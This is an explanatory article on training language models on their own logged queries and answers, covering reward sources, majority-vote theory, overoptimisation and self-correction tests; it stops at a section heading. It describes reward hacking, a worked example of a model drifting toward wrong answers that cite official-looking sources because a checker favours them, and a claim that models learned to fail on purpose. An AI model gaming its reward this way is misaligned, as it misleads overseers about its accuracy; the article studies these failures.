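# Training a model on its own logged queries and answers: how continuous self-correction loops work and where they fail

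## How a loop turns every query and answer into training

A large language model produces its answers from its weights, the billions of numbers that training sets, and in most products those numbers stay fixed from one release to the next. A continuous self-correction loop keeps changing them. It logs what people ask the model and what the model answers, scores each answer automatically, and trains the model on the scores, again and again. Part of the appeal is thrift: Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, point out that a model in use meets a constant stream of real tasks and gains nothing from them. The price of human labels matters too. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, argue that human supervision costs too much to scale, and that reliable labels become hard to get at all once models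 match or pass the experts who would write them. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning training on answers that a program can check.)

"Self-correction" can also mean that a model rereads and improves its own draft within a single conversation. This does not change the weights, so the next user gets a model with the same faults. Other systems keep the weights fixed but store notes. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent turns the feedback on each task into a short written insight, which it looks up when a similar task comes along. Feedback that only marked each task right or wrong raised its success rate to 1.6 times that of an agent with a fixed reference library, and after-the-fact corrections raised it to 2.6 times. An operator can read such a note and delete it, while a change to the weights is harder to inspect and can affect everything the model does, for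 every user. According to *Learning on the Job*, updating the weights also requires training hardware, risks erasing old skills, and calls for a new round of evaluation and safety testing each time.

Continuous self-correction loops adapt a system by updating its weights, but a system may not need to change its weights at all. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) treats notes and weight updates as two channels that developers should study together.

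### One exchange, five stages

Suppose a user asks a model how many working days there are from Monday 2 March to Friday 27 March 2026, counting both dates and ignoring public holidays. The right answer is 20, but the model answers 19, and the user replies that it left out the first day.

The loop first logs the query, the answer and the user's reply. It must also record which version of the model wrote the answer and what probability it assigned to each token (a word or piece of a word), because the training step uses those probabilities.

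Next, the loop gives the exchange a numerical score, called the reward. Whatever produces the score is called the checker. In this example, the answer might get a reward of −1 because the user complained.

The loop then selects which exchanges to train on. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a loop for personal assistants, trains on the assistant's main replies and skips housekeeping requests, such as those that tidy its memory. It also drops any reply that scores zero. If the user leaves after an answer, there is no next message to judge it by, so the answer is left out of the training data whether the user was satisfied or disgusted. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), a system that offers continual learning behind an ordinary chat interface, selects mainly by age. Exchanges wait in a buffer, training draws from it at random, and the oldest drop out.

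The system then updates the model's weights. A careful system also has a release gate, a set of tests the updated model must pass before it replaces the one in use. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, warns that without checks for regressions, privacy and security can degrade unnoticed from one release to the next. Research prototypes tend to omit the gate. Fallah and colleagues load new weights straight into the model serving users, and Wang and colleagues do so at set synchronization points. Neither group's published algorithm includes a test between training and use.

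### What the update does

Reinforcement learning, the usual method for the update, treats the model as a policy: a probability distribution over possible answers to a query. Asked about the working days, the model might give "19" a probability of 70 per cent and "20" a probability of 20. Training shifts those probabilities. In its simplest form, the policy-gradient rule fits on one line:

change in weights = step size × (reward − average reward) × ∇ log π(answer | query)

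The last term is the direction to nudge the weights to make this answer more probable. The bracket sets the sign and size of the nudge, so answers that score above the average become more likely and those below it less likely. If the model writes eight answers and the checker gives 1 to the two that say 20 and 0 to the other six, the average is 0.25. The two good answers each get a nudge of +0.75, and the others each get −0.25.

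That line doesn't include ground truth, meaning whether the answer is right, established independently of the checker. If the checker had rewarded 19, the same arithmetic would have made the model more likely to answer 19. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) acknowledges that training on a stand-in reward relies on the hope that raising it will also raise the true reward. When the stand-in reward rises but performance on the task doesn't improve, researchers call it reward hacking.

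Researchers in a lab can ask a model the same question eight times and compare the answers, but a real user gets only one answer. Fallah and colleagues therefore rule out GRPO, a popular training algorithm that compares answers within a group. Wang and colleagues keep GRPO's update rule but replace the comparison with the raw score, so all answers scored +1 are reinforced equally, whether they were excellent or only adequate.

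Most recipes also include a brake. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) writes the goal of training as

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

where the reference model is usually a frozen copy of the model from before training, and KL divergence measures how far the trained model's answers have moved from those of the copy. The number β sets how much that movement costs. The penalty exists because the reward is, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts it, at best a proxy, and a model that optimises a proxy hard enough will find its weak points. The brake cannot tell a good move from a bad one; it taxes both. Nor does everyone use it: *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent training recipes drop the penalty. In a loop that runs for months the choice of reference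 matters as well, since if each round measures its distance from the previous release, many small permitted steps can add up to a large one.

The age of the data also limits the loop. Logged answers are on-policy only if they came from the same version of the model that the loop is now updating, so they go stale as updates change the model. Training can compensate up to a point by weighting each old answer by how much more or less probable it has become since it was logged, and capping that weight. Fallah and colleagues kept exchanges in the buffer for 1, 5, 25 or 50 updates. Reusing old exchanges helped up to 25 updates. Beyond that, training became unstable, although one of their algorithms remained stable at 50.

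This dependence is circular, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes of reinforcement learning in general. Each policy writes the answers that the next policy learns from, so a mistake that the checker rewards in one round appears more often in the next round's log.

### Where the score comes from

The loop then depends on what information the checker adds that the model did not already have. That information commonly comes from four sources.

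The cheapest source of rewards is the model itself. He and colleagues divide these rewards into two families, one based on confidence and the other on agreement. A confidence reward favours answers in which the model's next-token probabilities are sharply peaked, on the assumption that a confident model tends to be correct. An agreement reward is usually based on a majority vote. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes sampling 16 answers to the same query, treating the most frequent as correct, and giving a reward of 1 to each answer that matches it and 0 to the rest. Voting shows how much the model's answers vary, which no single answer can show, but it adds no outside information. If eleven of the sixteen answers about March give 19, the vote rewards the error and penalises every answer that gives the correct 20. Voting also needs answers that a program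 can compare, so it works for sums but not for most of what people ask an assistant to do, as He and colleagues concede.

An LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to score or compare answers, can add information that the policy lacks. It may be a stronger model, or it may be given a marking guide or reference answer that the policy was not given. If the judge is a copy of the policy and is given only the query and the answer, it adds no new facts. Its grades can then help only if checking an answer is easier than producing one, which is true of some tasks but not others.

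The user's reply is a different kind of evidence, because users know what they meant and often know things about their own files, customers or deadlines that appear nowhere in the conversation. A reply such as "You left out the first day" contains information that the model lacked or failed to use when it answered. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) turns such replies into training by comparing the model's original behaviour, token by token, with what the model would have done had it seen the reply first. This evidence is less reliable when users don't know the answer themselves, since they may thank the model for a wrong one.

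The last source of feedback is an outside check, such as a test suite that runs the model's code, a calendar program that counts the days, or an error message from a tool. The model's own judgement does not affect how these checks behave. He and colleagues also count unlabelled text as a source of external rewards, where the model has to predict a passage that a person has already written. An outside check catches only the errors it covers, so a test suite that never tries an inclusive date range will pass a function that wrongly returns 19.

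Real systems mix these sources, and the label on the checker can mislead about which one is doing the work.

### OpenClaw-RL, a loop in full

OpenClaw-RL, which Princeton researchers introduced in March 2026, is a working example of the whole loop. According to The Decoder's article *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"*, it has no direct connection to the team behind OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on its user's own devices.

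Four components run in parallel. One serves the model to users, another hosts the environments where agents act (for a personal assistant, this is the user's device), a third judges past answers, and a fourth trains the model. None waits for the others, so the assistant can answer a new message while the judge is still scoring the previous answer.

The judge scores each answer after the next message or tool result arrives. It sees both the answer and what followed, and gives a score of +1, 0 or −1. The system can ask the judge several times and take the majority vote, but in most of the paper's experiments with general agents it asks once. The judge's prompt sets some rules that could have been different. An answer counts as a success if the user says thanks or moves on to the next thing. Any tool result without an error also counts as a success, so a command that runs without error on the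 wrong file gets a +1. A request to redo, rephrase or change something counts as a failure, and the prompt forbids the judge from treating it as a neutral new instruction. If a user liked a draft but then had a better idea and asked for a change, the model is still trained as though the draft were bad.

A single number gives little information about what went wrong, so the judge also checks the next message for a correction and condenses any it finds into a hint of one to three sentences, such as "Count the first day as well as the last." The system adds the hint to the original query, and the same model recalculates the token probabilities for its answer. With the hint, "19" becomes less probable and "20" more probable. Training then shifts the probabilities the model gives without the hint towards the revised ones, which indicate where the answer should change and in which direction. Bad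 hints can destabilise training, so the system drafts several and keeps the one whose resulting predictions overlap most with the model's predictions without a hint. It also limits how far any one token's probability can move.

The paper's main result is that the assistant aligned itself with users' preferences in about 10.3 sessions, averaged over three simulated users who all trained one shared model. A 32-billion-parameter language model played a student who wanted homework answers that did not look machine-made, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. Each preference amounted to a surface feature: no bold type or numbered lists for the student, at least 100 tokens for the teaching assistant, and warm phrases such as "well done!" for the teacher. The count stopped when the assistant's opening reply met the preference in three sessions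 in a row.

The tasks were school arithmetic, but the instructions said that the simulated student could not solve the homework and that the other two knew nothing about its content, so none of them was in a position to object to a wrong answer. In one of the published before-and-after examples, the answer is right both times, and the bold type is gone from the second. The experiment is decent evidence that a loop can pick up a style from conversation, but it did not test whether a loop can learn to give correct answers.

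The loop's advantage over note-taking is smaller than its headline result. With one shared model, Mem0, a system that stores memories outside the weights, needed 14.5 sessions and the loop needed 10.3. When each user had a separate model, there was almost no difference, with the loop needing 15.0 sessions and Mem0 15.1. Fallah and colleagues found a clear advantage for weight updates on a harder task, in which a model had to keep to its instructions while an attacker adapted to it. Their best training method raised the success rate from 27.2 to 75.2 per cent, whereas placing past examples in the prompt left it at 24.1. But in that task a verifier checked each response against set rules, which gave the loop a more reliable training signal than a user's mood.

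Wang and colleagues also tested the judge on tasks with outside checks, where its votes could supplement ground truth instead of replacing it. Adding the judge's step-by-step votes to the verified outcome raised accuracy from 0.19 to 0.25 for agents that solve mathematics problems with tools, and from 0.31 to 0.33 for agents that operate a screen.

### Learning from lessons instead of scores

Dong and colleagues, at Microsoft Research, propose a loop that doesn't use the number. In online experiential learning, the model reads the logs of its own past attempts and writes down general lessons from them. A frozen copy of the model, with the lessons in its prompt, then acts as teacher. The student sees the same situations without the lessons and trains until its token probabilities match the teacher's. The lessons are then stored in the weights and no longer need to be in the prompt. The improved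 model goes back into use, collects better logs, and the cycle repeats.

The tests were two small text games whose rules the model had to discover. In one, it had to cross a three-by-three frozen lake with two holes, and in the other, it had to push a single box onto a target. In the box game, a 4-billion-parameter model won 7.5 per cent of the time at the start and 21.4 per cent after one round. Training on the raw logs instead of the lessons raised the starting win rate to only 7.8 per cent, which suggests that even a large set of logged conversations may have little value as it stands. Lessons also worked better when they came from the model's own play. On the frozen lake, a smaller model went from 7.3 to 31.1 per cent with its own lessons, but only to 22.7 per cent with lessons from a larger model.

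The paper calls the method reward-free, which is true in the sense that nobody computes a score. But after every move, the games returned text indicating whether the move was legal, hit a wall, ended in a hole or reached the goal, which is a form of outside check. People chatting with an assistant seldom provide such reliable feedback, and Dong and colleagues did not test the method on those conversations.

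### Four jobs for people

Loops like these are meant to remove human intervention, which in ordinary training includes at least four jobs. People set the goal by writing down how the model should behave. They label answers, typically by choosing the better of two; Lambert describes how developers then train a reward model on those preferences and use it to score new answers. People also audit what the model does in practice and approve releases. Whether a machine can take over is a separate question for each job, because success at one is little evidence that it can do the others.

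Automatic scoring takes over labelling more directly than any other job. Labelling is also the job whose cost grows with every query, so the economic case for automating it is strong. Companies such as Cursor, which makes a code editor, already train on their users' reactions.

Someone still has to set the goal when a loop has no human labellers. In OpenClaw-RL, someone did this in the judge's prompt, by deciding that a change request counts as a failure and a tool call without an error counts as a success. Every score the loop produces depends on those few lines.

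The value of an audit depends on its independence from the checker. A human audit sample is a random sample of logged answers that people check and keep out of training. If the checker did the auditing instead, it would most likely accept the same wrong answers again, and the audit would overstate how accurate the answers are.

Wang and colleagues' published procedure has no step for approving releases. New weights go live at the next synchronization point, and the next user to write is the first to try them. Wang and colleagues warn that misleading or malicious feedback could poison a model that learns this way, and they call for stronger filtering of the training data. Such a filter acts before the update, so a separate check is still needed to decide whether the updated model is fit to serve.

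## What theory says a model can gain from its own checks

A model's own checks bring in no outside facts, so it isn't obvious why training on them should help. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, relate this puzzle to the data-processing inequality, a result in information theory which says that processing data can lose information about the world but cannot add any. If the weights don't contain the information needed to work out how many working days fall between two dates in March, the model can't get it by checking its own answers.

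Models trained this way do sometimes improve, though. The leading explanation is that they had the information all along and failed to use it.

### Knowledge that is hard to reach

A language model writes one token at a time, and the most likely first word doesn't always begin the most likely reply. Suppose a model starts its reply with "Four" 60 per cent of the time and with "Counting" 40 per cent of the time. After "Four", the probability is spread across several continuations, and the most likely one gets only 30 per cent. After "Counting", one continuation gets 90 per cent. The most likely reply that starts with "Counting" therefore has a probability of 36 per cent, while the most likely one that starts with "Four" has 18 per cent. A model that always picks the most likely next word will give the "Four" reply, even though it is half as likely.

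Finding the most likely complete reply requires searching through possible replies. Huang and colleagues show that this search is NP-hard in the worst case, which means nobody knows a fast general method for it. Calculating the probability of a given reply takes only multiplication. The difficulty is therefore computational, and extra computation can overcome it without new facts.

Huang and colleagues use the word sharpening for any process that tilts a model towards answers with a higher self-reward, meaning a score computed from the model alone. A fully sharpened model would answer each query x with

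the answer y that maximises self-reward(y | x)

The simplest self-reward is the log of the probability the model assigns to the whole answer. Another is a grade the same model gives when acting as a judge. One way to sharpen is to sample many answers to each query, keep the one with the highest self-reward, and train the model on the kept answers. The trained model can then produce in one attempt an answer that previously took many.

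The answers to which a model assigns the highest probability aren't guaranteed to be its best, so Huang and colleagues tested the link empirically. They sampled 50 answers to each query, using seven models and six tasks, and kept the most probable answer. This often worked better than choosing the most probable token at every step. Phi-3.5-Mini, a small model, assigned noticeably higher probabilities to correct solutions to competition mathematics problems than to incorrect ones.

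The good answer also has to turn up among the samples. If a model gives the right answer once in a thousand attempts, sixteen samples will miss it about 98 times in 100, leaving the filter no right answer to keep. Huang and colleagues call this coverage, and they prove that sampling and filtering depends on it. In their theory, reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can avoid this requirement. A loop that logs one answer per user, with no extra sampling, is poorly suited to either method.

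### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, offer a way to measure how much a model's checks are worth before anyone trains on them. Take the model's answers, reweight or filter them by its own checks, and compare the average quality before and after:

generation-verification gap = average quality after reweighting − average quality before

They also define a relative version, which divides the gain on each query by the room left for improvement. A model that is already right 99 per cent of the time can gain at most one percentage point, and its remaining errors are likely to be hard to spot.

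The gap matters because it sets a floor under what one round of training will achieve. If the trained model reproduces the quality of the filtered answers to within an error ε, then

new quality − old quality ≥ gap − ε

The improvement can also exceed the gap, for reasons that have little to do with self-checking. Song and colleagues saw this in two of their models and traced the excess to formatting. After one round, the models had learned to put the answer where the grading program checked for it.

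A positive gap requires answers to vary in quality and the checks to track that quality. If the checks always give better answers more weight, the gap is certain to be positive. If they give better answers less weight, filtering makes the results worse, and the model can't detect this from the checks alone. Song and colleagues point out that a small set of answers with known ground truth would be enough to detect the problem and reverse the weighting.

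Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per query from models of different sizes. On trivia questions, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2 was right 41 per cent of the time, and filtering the answers by the model's own checks changed that figure by less than a third of a percentage point. On four-by-four sudoku puzzles, the same model solved only 9 per cent, but filtering added 17 percentage points. The 7-billion-parameter version gained nothing from filtering on the sudokus. A particular model may be unable to check a sudoku, even though complexity theory implies that checking a large one is easier than solving it.

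These models date from 2024, and the size at which the ability appears has probably changed since. The contrast between trivia and puzzles is likely to last longer, because checking who won a prize in 1931 requires the same fact as answering the question, while checking a finished sudoku grid requires only the rules.

When Song and colleagues repeated the cycle on school mathematics problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The answers also became less varied. The trained models were more likely than before to get at least one answer right when given a handful of attempts per problem, but less likely when given many. Song and colleagues suggest that the checks had rejected rare but correct answers, so the model settled on a wrong answer to some problems.

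### Where majority voting leads

He and colleagues worked out what happens if training on a majority-vote reward simply continues. They start from the usual goal of average reward minus β times the KL divergence. This goal has a known exact solution, which multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(reward/β) and then rescales so that everything adds up to 1. Since a majority-vote reward is either 1 or 0, answers that match the majority are multiplied by e^(1/β) and the others by 1. In terms of odds,

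new odds of the majority answer = old odds × e^(1/β)

Suppose a model is asked for the number of working days in March and answers 19 with probability 40 per cent, 20 with 35 per cent and 18 with 25 per cent. The right answer is 20. With β = 1, the multiplier is about 2.72, so one round raises the odds of 19 from 0.67 to 1.81, a probability of 64 per cent. Three more rounds raise it to 83, 93 and 97 per cent, and the probability of 20 falls to under 2 per cent. If 20 had started as the most likely answer, at 40 per cent, the same four rounds would have raised it to 97 per cent.

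"Majority" here means the most common answer, even if its probability is low. When He and colleagues checked the theorem on four individual mathematics problems, the probability of the leading answer rose from between 7 and 15 per cent to above 98 per cent after 50 updates.

The theorem states that the majority answer's probability converges to 1, with the remaining error shrinking by a roughly constant factor each round. It assumes that the majority answer stays the same throughout and that training keeps making progress. The first assumption is plausible with many samples per query, but less so with eight or sixteen when two answers are close. For the second, the main text requires only that the probability rise every round, which doesn't guarantee convergence to 1 because the probability could keep rising but level off at 80 per cent. The proof in the appendix uses the stronger condition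 that each update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to that round's optimum.

That fraction is well below 1 in practice, because each update takes only one step towards the optimum. If every update covers a tenth of the distance, the first round in the example raises the probability of answering 19 from 40 to about 42 per cent. The model still ends up in the same place, but reaching 97 per cent takes roughly fifty rounds instead of four.

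The choice of reference model, by contrast, changes where the loop ends up. He and colleagues' derivation measures KL divergence from the current policy, which changes each round. If the reference were frozen at the original model, the exact solution would be 64 per cent in every round, because the KL penalty would still count the distance the model had already moved. A loop that treats each release as the new reference resets that penalty to zero every time.

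The theorem also implies that, on the queries it trains on, a fully sharpened model is right exactly as often as the majority vote was before training. If single answers are right 60 per cent of the time and the vote is right 70 per cent of the time, training can gain at most ten points on those queries. This explains how self-training can help without new information. An operator could get the same ten points without changing the weights by sampling several answers and taking the majority vote, but training removes the need for the extra samples.

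He and colleagues sketch a proof for rewards based on confidence instead of agreement, and note that a rigorous version would need further conditions. One popular confidence measure, which rewards the model for moving away from a uniform distribution over tokens, needs a separate analysis.

### Filtering once and optimising for a long time

Suppose the loop has a better checker than a majority vote. The model is right 70 per cent of the time, and the checker passes 95 per cent of right answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it passes 665 right ones and 60 wrong ones, so 91.7 per cent of the accepted answers are right, 21.7 points more than without the checker. An operator might reasonably judge this checker good enough for training.

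Now suppose that the checker's mistakes follow a pattern. Of the 300 wrong answers, 30 are of a kind that always passes, perhaps because they cite an official-looking source. The other 270 pass one time in nine. The checker still accepts 60 wrong answers, so every average is the same as before. But wrong answers with the citation now earn a reward of 1.0, while right answers earn 0.95 on average. Training that increases the reward will therefore push the model toward citing such sources.

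The preference is slight and hardly shows at first. The table uses the update from the majority-vote example, with β = 1 and the reference reset at each round. It treats each kind of answer as a single unit with its average reward.

| Round | Right answers | Wrong answers that always pass | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 3% | 0.73 |
| 1 | 83% | 4% | 0.84 |
| 6 | 94% | 5% | 0.95 |
| 30 | 84% | 16% | 0.96 |
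| 63 | 50% | 50% | 0.98 |
| 100 | 14% | 86% | 0.99 |

For the first six rounds, the loop works as intended and the ordinary wrong answers disappear. After that, the only gain left is the difference between a reward of 0.95 and one of 1.0, and accuracy falls while the reward slowly rises. Round 6 would have been the ideal place to stop, but someone would have to compare answers with ground truth to know that, because the reward doesn't show it.

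The checker in this example judges 90.5 per cent of the original model's answers correctly. That figure doesn't bound the outcome of training, because training changes the mix of answers the checker sees. If the wrong answers that always pass had made up one answer in 10,000 instead of 3 in 100, no ordinary test of the checker would have detected them, and they would still have become as common as the right answers after about 180 rounds.

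A single pass of filtering is much safer, since it can favour the exploit over a right answer by at most a factor of 1/0.95. But in a continuous loop that repeatedly filters and retrains, this factor compounds, and the two kinds of answer become equally common after about sixty passes. The same arithmetic applies to the KL penalty. As long as the rewards stay fixed, 100 rounds at β = 1 with a moving reference produce exactly the same model as a single optimisation at β = 0.01, where the penalty barely restrains the model.

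### Over-optimised reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI measured curves of this shape in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which tested how far a model can optimise against a learned reward before quality suffers. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised against the smaller models and tracked the large model's score.

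The true score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they fitted two formulas:

keeping the best of n samples: true score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: true score = d × (a − b × log d)

The number a describes how quickly optimisation raises the score at the start, and b how strongly the reward model's faults lower it later. For the best of n samples, the peak comes at d = a/(2b). Gao and colleagues chose the formula using up to 1,000 samples per query, and it held when they tested it with up to 60,000. Larger reward models, and ones trained on more comparisons, gave better true scores. A KL penalty acted much like stopping early. The run ended sooner on the same curve and did not reach a higher peak, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

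They also considered whether random error could explain the fall. If the learned reward were the true score plus independent noise, either bell-shaped or bounded, then raising the reward would always raise the true score, though by a smaller amount. Since the true score fell, the errors cannot all have been noise of this kind. Patterned errors, like the citation in the example, can cause such a fall.

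Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train the policy directly on preference data and found that the formula described these methods well. The study used GPT-4's verdicts as a stand-in for the truth.

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They model the task as picking the best from a large set of possible answers whose true rewards are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The policy may use M pairwise comparisons and may move at most K, measured in KL divergence, from its starting point. Its gain then satisfies

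gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given query. The K term limits the gain because a policy that stays close to its starting point can only be so selective, even with perfect information. The M term limits it because M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, and the policy knows nothing about any others. Aouad and colleagues also construct a policy that comes within a constant factor of the bound.

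Because of the logarithm, adding data is an inefficient way to make the loop safer. With p = 1, doubling the attainable gain from a base of 1,000 comparisons would take several trillion comparisons. The formula also implies that K, the limit on how far the model may move from the original, should grow in step with log(pM). A tighter limit gives up gains that the comparisons could support, while a looser one risks over-optimisation. A loop that keeps moving away from its original model while its checker learns nothing new will eventually go further than its comparisons can support.

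Aouad and colleagues report that their law explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in experiments where a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the preferences. That model stands in for the truth, as in the 2022 work, so both sets of results show how far one learned reward departs from another. People's judgements may differ from a reward model's in ways that neither experiment covers.

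### Retraining on verified outputs

Many loops generate answers, discard those that fail a check, retrain on the rest and repeat, without maximising a score. Models trained repeatedly on their own unchecked output tend to lose quality and variety, which researchers call model collapse. This differs from the collapse seen in reward training, where a score keeps rising as accuracy drops. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) study whether a check prevents model collapse and, if it does, where the loop ends up.

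The theory uses linear regression, where a model is a list of coefficients and there is one true list. The checker's estimate of the coefficients is a region with a centre and a radius. It accepts any data point compatible with that region and rejects the rest, giving no other feedback. The true coefficients lie inside the region but not necessarily at its centre.

In the short run, checking can improve a model even if the checker is somewhat inaccurate. A model fitted to little data has random errors in its coefficients, and retraining it after rejecting implausible outputs reduces those errors. It also biases the coefficients towards the checker's centre. The retrained model beats the original as long as the reduction in random error outweighs the added bias.

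In the long run the pull wins. Yi and colleagues prove that, for some constant ρ between 0 and 1,

expected squared distance from the checker's centre after k rounds ≤ ρ^(2k) × the distance at the start + sampling noise

where "distance" on the right is also squared and averaged, and the noise vanishes if each round uses more accepted samples than the last. So the loop converges to the checker's centre. It converges to the truth only if the two coincide. With a slightly biased checker the model improves, levels off and may get worse again, and with a badly biased one it ends up worse than it began. A stricter checker gets there faster but does not change the endpoint.

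A checker that accepts the true answer can still drive a model away from it. Suppose a model's estimates of a quantity scatter around its true value, 20, and a checker accepts anything from 15 to 23. The upper limit is closer to 20 than the lower limit is, so the checker rejects more high estimates than low ones, and the average accepted estimate falls a little below 20. Retraining on the accepted estimates centres the model on that lower average. Further rounds of checking and retraining continue the drift until the average reaches 19, midway between the limits, where the checker rejects as many high estimates as low ones.

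Yi and colleagues tested the theory on a small image generator trained on 500 handwritten digits. After 40 rounds of generating, filtering and retraining, it scored 21.2 on a standard measure of distance from real images (lower is better), close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on all 60,000 available images. The best checkers had been trained on that full set, so the loop was in effect passing their knowledge to the generator. With weaker checkers, the generator stopped improving early or got worse.

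They also ran 15 rounds with a small language model that summarises news, and filtering again produced early gains that then levelled off. In this experiment, the filter compared each summary with a reference summary of the same article, which is close to ground truth, so the result isn't evidence about a language model trained against a biased checker.

The theory assumes a fixed checker that is separate from the model. If the model is its own checker, the centre may move during training, and the proof no longer applies. If the reward is a grade the model gives itself, training can also raise the grade without changing the answer. Yi and colleagues acknowledge, too, that language has no single list of true coefficients. Still, their result and the majority-vote theorem use quite different mathematics to reach the same main conclusion, that repeated training brings the model to whatever the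 checker favours and ground truth affects the outcome only through the checker.

### Does the selection have to come from outside?

Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026) go further in *Survival is the Only Reward*, arguing that a self-training system can keep improving only if something outside the model decides which data to keep. They argue that a second model can't be the judge, because the two models will start to cooperate tacitly. Instead, they say data should be selected by the physical consequences of the model's actions, which they claim makes it impossible to optimise a proxy.

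Their demonstration gave a 7-billion-parameter model access to a network of simulated computers and told it to free storage space. The model wrote code, the code ran, and only attempts that freed space went into the next round's training data. Three copies of the model went through 13 versions each. The copy trained on all its past successes went from freeing 3 per cent of the available space to 17 per cent. A copy trained only on successes from its three latest rounds went from 3 to 9 per cent.

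The remaining copy learned from its three best-performing earlier rounds. It rose from 4 per cent to almost 12 and then fell back to 6. Dodgson and colleagues plausibly attribute the fall to a training set that mixed successful but incompatible strategies. But this copy faced the same outside selection as the other two, so outside selection was not enough to keep a loop improving.

The experiment doesn't show that it is necessary, either. Showing that would require a comparison with copies selected by their own judgement or by another model, which Dodgson and colleagues didn't run. They also didn't entirely eliminate the proxy, because people chose storage space as the thing to gain and the system prompt told the model to pursue it.

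One side effect suggests that physical consequences can also reward the wrong behavior. In two of the copies, the share of code that worked at the first attempt fell to zero during the training rounds. Dodgson and colleagues interpret this as the models learning to fail on purpose to get informative error messages. The drop may instead have come from how the training data was built. Every step of a successful attempt went into the data with equal credit, including code that had failed along the way, and attempts with more failures contributed more steps. Training on that data would teach a model to fail first whether or not failing was useful.

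The standard reply to the claim is that checking can be easier than solving. If it is, a model can generate a useful signal without an outside judge, because the check uses computation that the model did not do when it answered. The sudoku result is a small example. He and colleagues also report that models trained on their own checks of arithmetic puzzles kept improving where a confidence reward failed. They class such checks as external, even though the model performs them, because adding up the numbers remains an equally good test as answers become more sophisticated.

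That reply holds for questions that contain everything needed to test an answer. The question about working days in March is one of these, because the two dates determine the result. A model whose reasoning gave 19 can list the days one by one and find 20. But if a model is asked whether a customer's contract has lapsed, and the end date is in a file it hasn't seen, no amount of rereading its answer will supply the date.

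## Tests of whether models can see their own mistakes

In theory, repeated training leads a model to produce whatever its checker favours, so the results depend heavily on how well real models check answers. Researchers can measure this without any training by giving a model answers with known faults and counting how many faults it finds.

### Rereading without help

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of this test in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They asked a model to answer a question, review its answer for problems, and then answer again using that review. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5 per cent to 91.5 after one round of review and 89.0 after two. On multiple-choice common-sense questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8 per cent to 38.1 after one round.

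Self-correction can easily lower an accurate model's score, because most of the answers it could change are already right. If GPT-4's review had overturned one right answer in twenty, its score would have fallen by 4.8 points, more than the 4.5 points it could have gained by fixing every error. When Huang, Chen and colleagues used the answer key to stop GPT-4 from revising right answers, its score rose to 97.5 per cent instead. They found that some earlier reports of successful self-correction had used answer keys in the same way. A survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), also concluded that self-correction works on tasks with reliable outside feedback.

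A model may leave an error alone because it doesn't know better, or because it does know better and carries on regardless. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by placing an identical error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. When a user claims that 1 + 1 is 3, the model objects. When its own reply already contains that claim, it often just stops there. Tsui measured the difference as

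blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the percentage drop in its correction rate when errors appear in its own replies instead of in users' messages. A model that corrects 80 per cent of users' errors but only 28 per cent of its own has a blind spot of 65 per cent. The average was 64.5 per cent across 14 open models that did not reason at length before answering. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent, so the models mostly had the knowledge they needed. Tsui attributes the problem to training examples, which nearly always show polished answers and hardly ever show a writer correcting a mistake.

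A loop can avoid much of this if its judge reads the answer in a fresh prompt, because the answer is then presented as someone else's text. But this helps far less with the mistakes models actually make. When Tsui showed models errors they had made and left uncorrected, presented as if from an outside source, they caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest.

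Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, have changed the results of these tests since 2023. Tsui found that their blind spot was small and sometimes negative, meaning that they recovered slightly more often from errors in their own text than from errors in other text. Qwen3-14B, which can run with or without reasoning, reached the right answer after a planted error about 12 per cent of the time without reasoning and 84 per cent with it. The training data for such models contains many corrected mistakes, and Tsui attributes part of the improvement to reinforcement learning against known answers. These models can therefore correct themselves without help, but they learned to do so at least partly from outside checks.

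Noticing a slip while working through a problem is also easier than deciding whether a finished answer is good. The judge in a self-correction loop has to do the latter, often with answers from a model about as capable as itself.

### Faults that a user pointed out

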